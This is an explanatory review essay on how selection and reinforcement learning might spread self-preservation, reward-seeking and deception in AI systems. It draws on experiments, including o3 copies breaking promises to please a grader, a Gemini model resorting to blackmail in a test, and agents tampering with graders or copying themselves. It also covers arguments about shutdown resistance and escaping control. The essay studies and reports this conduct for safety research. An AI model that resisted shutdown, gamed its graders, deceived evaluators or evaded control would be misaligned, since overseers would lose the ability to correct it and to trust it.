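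This is one small study, with three runs per condition and a single type of simulated body. It shows that selection can replace an outdated means of survival. Time near food still extended a controller's life after either change, so the study does not show what happens when survival pressure stops. A simple extension would be to make the clock run at the same speed everywhere from lifetime 50 and measure how long the bodies keep returning to food.

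### How unused abilities disappear

When an ability stops being useful, a population can lose it through drift or selection. In drift, mutations that break the ability do no harm, so they build up by chance. Selection removes the ability faster if losing it saves time or energy.

A self-copying program might use 20 instructions for a function its world no longer rewards. If each instruction has a 0.25% chance of a damaging mutation per generation, only about 0.7% of lineages will still have all 20 intact after 100 generations of drift. At a tenth of that mutation rate, 61% will. If losing the function also lets a program copy itself 2% faster, mutants without it can grow from one in 1,000 to half the population in about 350 generations.

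In digital organisms like those in Ostrowski's *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, researchers can test which process caused the loss of a function. They can add only the mutation that broke the function to the parent program and measure how fast the program copies itself. Faster copying suggests selection, while no change in speed suggests drift. If copying is slower, the mutation probably spread alongside a helpful one.

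The same reasoning applies to self-preserving behaviour. Constant watchfulness uses energy, so selection should remove it in a world without predators. A reflex that uses no energy until a predator appears would decay only through drift, and might still work if predators returned many generations later.

Disuse can also leave a population stuck in its old way of life. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* uses simulations to show that adapting to a common environment interferes with adapting to a rarer one, even when doing well in one does not make an organism worse in the other. If the common environment occurs 95% of the time, a mutation that improves performance there by 10% raises average performance by 9.5%. An equal improvement in the rare environment raises it by only 0.5%, so selection favours it only weakly. The population can become trapped in a poor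 niche, especially if its members rarely exchange genes.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, using rewards from an automated grader. Researchers have studied how this process spreads traits such as cheating and deference to users. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average level changes under selection.

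Let s be 1 for an output that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait gain more probability than outputs without it. The trait can spread because it is more common among outputs that score well, even if the grader does not reward the trait itself. A second term in the equation covers traits measured inside the network, where the same output can receive a different trait score after an update.

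Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a user, but the model earned reward only for correct answers. To see how following hints can spread, suppose a model that cannot do arithmetic answers 100 four-option questions, and the hints are right half the time. The model follows the hint 40 times and otherwise guesses among the other three options.

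| What the model does | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 20 | 20 |
| Ignores the hint | 10 | 50 |

If an update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.35 and of wrong answers by 0.85, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 44%. If the advantage stays the same at every update, the share reaches about 95% after 20 updates. If the hints are right only a quarter of the time, following them is no better than guessing, and the share does not rise.

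The real results had the same pattern. Small models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a separate test where all the hints were wrong. Hints that were right a quarter of the time or less had almost no lasting effect. The test answers did not influence training, so nothing penalised the models for following hints in the test, just as nothing could correct Shkolnikov's frozen controllers.

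Self-preserving behaviour could spread in the same way. If interruptions often stop an agent from getting its reward, outputs that prevent interruptions will be more common among its successes. Some outputs must already show the behaviour, because this kind of training cannot amplify a trait that never appears. The equation accounts for changes between two points in training but cannot forecast a whole run.

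### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model in which even a strategy that is very unlikely at the start can dominate if training is varied enough.

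A model might learn a separate trick for each training environment, or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. In this example, both succeed equally often, each update multiplies the influence of whatever succeeded by 1.01, and the general habit starts with one ten-thousandth of the influence of any trick.

| Environments | Growth of each trick over 1,000 updates | Growth of the general habit | Final influence of the habit relative to one trick |
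|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 21,000-fold | About 21,000-fold | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1.1-fold | About 21,000-fold | 1.9 |

With 100 environments, each environment-specific trick receives only 10 updates, while the general habit receives all 1,000. A general habit of staying in operation would have the same advantage if it helped the model earn reward in most of its environments, but not if the model could complete its tasks without interruption.

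Selection can also act on whole models after training, because developers and users run more copies of some models than of others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the running copies of a model family as a lineage that inherits a way of choosing between two objectives. The rewarded objective can change between generations, and it changes for all copies at once.

Suppose one objective earns reward in seven generations out of ten and the other in the remaining three. Each copy that pursues the rewarded objective leaves two copies, and the rest leave none. If 70% of the copies pursue the objective that is rewarded more often, the lineage grows by a factor of about 2.3 over ten typical generations. If 90% do, it shrinks by half, and if all do, it dies out the first time the other objective earns reward. Changing conditions can therefore preserve two responses where constant conditions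 would preserve only one.

### What a selected model might want

These calculations track behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different motives. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives training can be expected to strengthen. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many internal patterns. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In their simplified model, training can strengthen several kinds of motive equally.

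| What the model wants | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or influence over its own later behaviour | It pursues what training strengthens, or something close to it | Probably keeps responding to whatever pressures it meets |
| A long-term aim that it can pursue only if developers deploy it | It performs well so that they will | Seeks long-term power |
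| Many narrow things, each relevant to certain tasks | Together, these drives cover the training tasks | Depends on the drives, and may look much like training |

A model with a long-term aim would show instrumental self-preservation, since it needs its current motives to survive training. A model that wanted influence for its own sake would come closer to having self-preservation as a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could distinguish this second model from a reward-seeker by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while a model that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would give the developers a reason to retrain it.

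Their theory does not settle which motive will appear. Long-term aims could be more likely because there are many possible ones, and all of them would lead a model to perform well in training. One commenter objects that the number of possible aims means little without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn. However, if a model with a long-term aim only ever has to earn reward, the parts of its network that serve the aim may deteriorate from disuse, just as a program can lose a function that isn't rewarded. The model would then seek only reward.

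The order of training could matter too. A model penalised early for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded, so its final behaviour need not be the highest-scoring one. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names reflection as the most important omission. A capable model might change its aims by thinking about them, in ways that would not be predictable from selection on its past behaviour.

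### Reward-seeking in new situations

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score through actions its designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program can do this without any notion of reward. A model seeks reward when it reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning, for example by avoiding cheating only because a grader might notice.

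*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to graders. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

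| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise across 14 coding tests, by varying amounts. When the documents instead put other authorities, such as users and developers, in conflict, the effect changed little during training. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more likely to act on anything they read.

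Training a model to cheat also made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to exploit its tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

These results concern transfer, because the models applied a sensitivity learned in training to invented preferences that were absent from that training. They are weaker evidence about entrenchment, since nobody continued the o3 run with training that penalised attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove because a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, which leaves training nothing to penalise. Similarly, good habits shielded harmful values from selection in Ackley and Littman's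 simulated world.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so the result does not contradict the o3 findings, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always turn a model into a reward-seeker.

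Traits can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a new model on responses written by an older one, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test and was often confused about the date. They found that removing examples that show an unwanted trait frequently fails to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts made no difference, but having a different teacher answer them eliminated both behaviours. Engels and Nanda do not know exactly which features of the data carry the traits. Their finding suggests that a trait selected in one model could appear in a successor that never underwent the same selection.

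### The missing test

None of these experiments trained a capable model under survival selection and then tested it in a different setting. Soubki's models learned to follow hints and Højmark's to please graders, while Shkolnikov's controllers were too simple to have any concept of shutdown. A direct test could combine parts of all three:

1. Take one language model and measure how often it resists shutdown before any further training. This gives a baseline for what it absorbed from human text.
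2. Train one group of copies in worlds where agents that run out of energy disappear and copies of the survivors replace them. Train a second group on the same tasks with unlimited energy. Describe both worlds in neutral words, without mentioning death or survival.
3. Test both groups in situations that have nothing to do with energy, such as an order to shut down after the task is complete or a plan to replace the model with a better one.
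4. Give the first group unlimited energy and continue training. Then reward it for accepting shutdown, and count how many updates it takes for any resistance to fall to the second group's level.

Each group would need many separate training runs, because agents within one run share a history and are not independent evidence. The groups should also be similarly skilled at their tasks, or a difference in competence could be mistaken for a difference in motive.

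If the survival-trained group resisted shutdown after finishing a task in 30% of trials and the other group in 28%, survival pressure would have added almost nothing to the model's existing tendency to resist. Rates of 30% and 3% would be strong evidence of transfer. If the survival-trained group's rate then fell to 3% after a few updates with unlimited energy, the behaviour would have transferred without becoming entrenched. A rate that stayed near 30% through long training that rewarded accepting shutdown would be the clearest evidence of entrenchment so far.

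Højmark's method could help identify the motive. Researchers could teach two copies of each trained model opposite beliefs about which of two harmless choices, such as two coding styles, leads developers to keep a model running. If the survival-trained models followed these beliefs much more closely than the other models did, even when neither choice affected their task or reward, attachment to the task could not easily explain the difference.

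Researchers could run the same design in the opposite direction. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that call for beneficial traits, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They then studied whether the effects were broad and persistent. Researchers could give some copies of a model this training before the survival worlds and others afterwards. This would show whether the order matters, and whether a model that has learned to accept correction still accepts it when that means running out of energy.

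## Arguments about capable AI systems

No one has directly tested how survival pressure affects a capable model, so predictions rely partly on argument. Some researchers expect competition between AI systems to produce self-preservation. Others expect self-preservation to follow from having almost any goal, and sceptics doubt both explanations.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will favour selfish AI systems even if most developers don't want them:

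1. AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and methods.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. These three conditions are enough for natural selection, and competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that could counteract it.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
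6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company that has to drop one of two AI systems will probably drop the one it can easily switch off and keep the one its daily operations depend on. After many such decisions, most of the systems still in use will be hard to remove, even if none of them tried to survive.

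The fifth step is open to challenge because Avida organisms evolved to die for their relatives. Hendrycks accepts that altruism can evolve in limited circumstances but expects that AI development will not provide them. Yet copies of a model share all their weights, so their relatedness is 1. If a developer withdrew a thousand other copies because one refused to shut down, selection would favour models whose copies accept shutdown. So selection for persistence acts on the model as a whole and need not make each running copy protect itself.

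### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept the first three steps but reject the conclusion, because dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and selection, yet it has produced meek and obedient dogs. A dog that attacks people is usually killed or kept from breeding, so aggressive dogs have fewer offspring.

On this view, the traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction. Blind selection, where nobody chooses the parents, tends to favour animals that look after themselves. Breeding favours whatever traits the breeder wants, such as viciousness in fighting dogs, so a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove those that show signs of selfishness.

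Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than aircraft, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. Plant breeders once understood their crops even less, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

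The comparison with aviation works best for failures that customers can see. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery and never notice the harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that developers select AI for usefulness rather than domination, and calls flattery the more serious danger because it can reinforce vulnerable users' delusions.

Breeding can also produce deception if breeders judge systems by how good they seem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one receives. If deceiving the evaluators raises a system's score above what its real ability earns, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, suppose an honest system scores 8 for usefulness, and a rival scores 7 for usefulness plus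 2 for misleading its evaluators. If computing power is proportional to the score, the rival's lineage grows by a factor of 9/8 relative to the honest one in each generation, and outnumbers it by about 3 to 1 after ten generations.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its motives from breeders only if it were already selfish, so the argument from deception is circular. This is a good reply to the idea of a system that plots to survive selection, but the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested had no motives to hide. An imperfect test was enough to select for that response. Boudry and Friederich add that developers would have to miss the problem for many generations. Ofria noticed the evasion in Avida, but his first correction led to a different form of it.

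Recent AI systems have also interfered with their evaluation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents in a 2026 test at OpenAI devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that the agents' developers had not bred such behaviour out of them, but it does not show that evolution made them selfish.

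### From breeding to uncontrolled selection

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed without human control, and competed for resources over many generations. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

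One argument for concern is that developers select AI for greater intelligence. Farmers, by contrast, bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that did not help the animals escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports researchers' concern that greater intelligence could help AI systems deceive people and evade control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it provides little evidence about how controllable a system would be if it could also write software and send messages.

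Control over copying is also becoming less centralised. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users may select for popularity, profit or the ability to attack computers. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan. The users' choices may cause harm, but they are still human choices, and their variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction.

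Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up operation removes 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies of an AI system, but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides well. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by 50. If the variant starts as one copy in a million and both types regrow equally fast, it outnumbers the ordinary copies by about 6 to 1 after four clean-ups.

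This process needs systems that can copy themselves without permission. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Sustained evolution would also need inherited variation and enough resources for the copies to keep running.

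Researchers disagree about how close existing methods are to this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to modify them and tests each new version. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry classes it as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls.

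AI systems might also direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that this would not be blind selection, because an intelligent system could plan its successors. But planning does not guarantee a good result. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao model agents that create several variants of themselves and keep the one they judge best. When the agents judge by the wrong standard, creating more variants only moves them towards the wrong behaviour faster.

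A commenter on Boudry's essay suggests that escaped AI would keep much of the docility bred into it, just as feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, however, helpful behaviour that humans established through control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it.

Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. Müller and colleagues argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for proof.

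### A missing instinct and a useful means

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct. They reason that natural selection gave animals their drives to survive and dominate, and that AI has not evolved under that kind of selection. They add that intelligence alone does not supply these drives, so AI systems will lack them unless someone builds them in.

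Language models complicate Zador and LeCun's argument, because they can learn human attitudes to death from their training text. The argument also depends on how developers continue to build AI. It would not apply to a system trained in an environment where only survivors left copies of themselves.

Stephen Omohundro's argument, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), does not require an instinct:

1. A capable system pursues a goal and can predict how its actions affect that goal.
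2. For almost any goal, the system will achieve less if someone switches it off.
3. The system will therefore try to stay on, unless its designers prevent this.

Zador and LeCun deny that AI will have a drive to survive, while Omohundro argues that it will try to survive to achieve its goals. Both could be right, because a system with no fear of death might still block its own shutdown to finish a task.

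In an online debate about Zador and LeCun's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, near a person who might switch it off. If the robot can stop that person without any penalty, doing so is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, and that sensible designers would add safeguards to its goals. The penalty needed to deter the robot from preventing a shutdown depends on its task. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 point, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off first. Preventing the shutdown is worth 0.01 points, so a penalty of 0.02 for interfering would deter the robot. If the robot instead expects to earn 100 points from future deliveries, preventing the same shutdown is worth 1 point, and the penalty would have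 to be more than 50 times as large. It would also have to cover every way of interfering that the robot might discover.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges Omohundro's second premise in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents with random desires would tend to choose. They would favour options that preserve their desires, leave less to chance and give them more choices later, but Gallow finds no general tendency towards self-preservation itself. Gallow concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

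Suppose an agent with random desires can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leads to another. It will prefer shutdown half the time. If staying on instead lets it choose among three outcomes, it will prefer staying on three-quarters of the time, because its favourite of the four outcomes is equally likely to be any of them. Survival is useful here because it keeps options open, so the tendency to prefer it depends on what the agent can do if it stays on.

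Developers do not give AI systems random goals, which limits what Gallow's result implies about real systems. Most paid work requires a system to keep running, so Omohundro's premise may hold for the goals involved in such work even if it fails for goals in general. But developers can choose short tasks and train systems to accept interruption.

Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) raises a different objection, that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected. A system might work out that shutdown would interrupt its task but not act on that conclusion. Omohundro's first premise describes an agent that consistently acts on such conclusions, and researchers have to test how closely a given AI system fits that description.

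### What human evolution suggests

Human evolution is the only known case in which selection produced highly intelligent agents. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception or decide not to have children. By analogy, training an AI system towards one objective may produce a system that pursues another.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues develop this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They treat evolution as a search process whose objective is reproductive success. It produced human brains, which search for ways to achieve their own objectives, such as food, comfort and affection. Pursuing these objectives usually led to descendants in ancestral conditions, and they were easier to act on than reproductive success itself.

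The analogy supports two predictions about survival pressure. An AI system might evolve to value things that usually accompany survival, such as energy or approval, rather than survival itself. Simulated agents have done something similar, as when Kanagawa and Doya's prey came to like the sight of pits surrounded by food. Alternatively, an AI system might evolve to value survival itself, as most people do. Selection for reproduction gave people a lasting and flexible concern for survival, and most fear death for its own sake, even in old age and in safe surroundings, though some still give their lives for others or for a cause.

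In posts published in 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution and AI training differ too much for the analogy to be informative. Evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding but cannot set each of its trillions of connections. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, directly adjusts the connections that produce a system's behaviour. On this view, AI training is more like learning during a person's life than like evolution.

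Pope applies this to the taste for ice cream, a common example of evolution's failure to control what people want. People today want ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, not because ancestral humans learned to like it and carried the habit into the modern world. The taste is therefore learned from an unsuitable reward, like the behavior of Bailey's simulated agents that collected useless coins. Developers can observe such a problem and change the reward, whereas evolution could not have adapted human rewards to ice cream before it existed.

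The objection that evolution is a poor guide to gradient training weakens estimates of AI risk based on the human case, but it does not show that gradient training always produces the intended goal. The experiments with o3 are more direct evidence on whether it does, because they used the kind of training that developers use. If the objection is right, human fear of death is also weak evidence that training AI under survival pressure would produce the same fear.

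### Designing the pressure

If training environments influence motives, developers could choose environments for that purpose. In *Competitive safety via gradated curricula* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo lists four kinds of training, from what he considers the safest to the most dangerous:

1. answering questions with a language model;
2. reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games;
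3. reinforcement learning on general tasks over long periods in large simulations;
4. reinforcement learning in competition with other agents.

Ngo suspected that the most dangerous kinds would also be the easiest routes to general intelligence. He suggested doing as much training as possible with the safer kinds and using the others only where necessary. Most survival worlds would fall into the last two groups. Developers have since trained the leading models on text first and added reinforcement learning later. This resembles the order Ngo suggested, though not necessarily for his reasons.

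In *Safety via selection for obedience* (2020), Ngo considers how to make competitive environments safer. Designers could reward agents for following other agents' instructions, for example by dividing a task between planners and workers. If obedience became a general habit, the workers might later follow human instructions too. But their obedience might not transfer, because workers that obey only for the reward might stop when another action would earn more.

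Masumori and Ikegami make nearly the opposite suggestion in their study of language models in Sugarscape. They see the agents' survival behaviour as a safety problem, but also as a possible basis for what they call ecological and self-organising alignment. If AI systems needed resources they could get only by cooperating with people, survival pressure would favour cooperation. Their experiments did not test this.

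Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution shows what would be required for helpfulness to protect a lineage of AI copies. Copies of an AI model often share the same computers and software, so one fault can stop them all. If people then restore only the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness improves the lineage's chance of surviving the fault.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each self-serving copy becomes 2 copies per generation and each helpful copy becomes 1.5. In one generation out of five, however, a fault stops every copy. People restore all the helpful copies, and a fraction a of the self-serving ones return anyway, because they can repair themselves or because people restore them by mistake. If a fraction f of the copies are helpful, the lineage's long-run growth per generation is

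(2 − 0.5f)^0.8 × (f + a(1 − f))^0.2.

The table shows the value of f that gives the fastest growth.

| Self-serving copies that return after a fault | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

If no self-serving copies return after a fault, a lineage without helpful copies dies out at the first one. If half of them return, the benefit of keeping helpful copies no longer outweighs the disadvantage, even though every lineage would still recover faster with more helpful copies. Dependence on humans therefore favours helpfulness only while people can identify the helpful systems and the others cannot easily recover without human help.

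Both conditions could fail over time. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour systems that devote resources to repairing themselves. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who leave it to others still benefit. Even when some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough to prevent the human population from declining.

Harris proposes judging AI systems by objective performance on well-defined tasks, so that they cannot gain resources by persuading a human evaluator. This would remove one reward for deception, but Avida's organisms evaded an objective measurement of how fast they copied themselves. Penalties also have limits in Lo and Zhao's model, where weak ones leave self-serving behaviour worthwhile and very strong ones can make it more rewarding to fake compliance or evade control than to comply.
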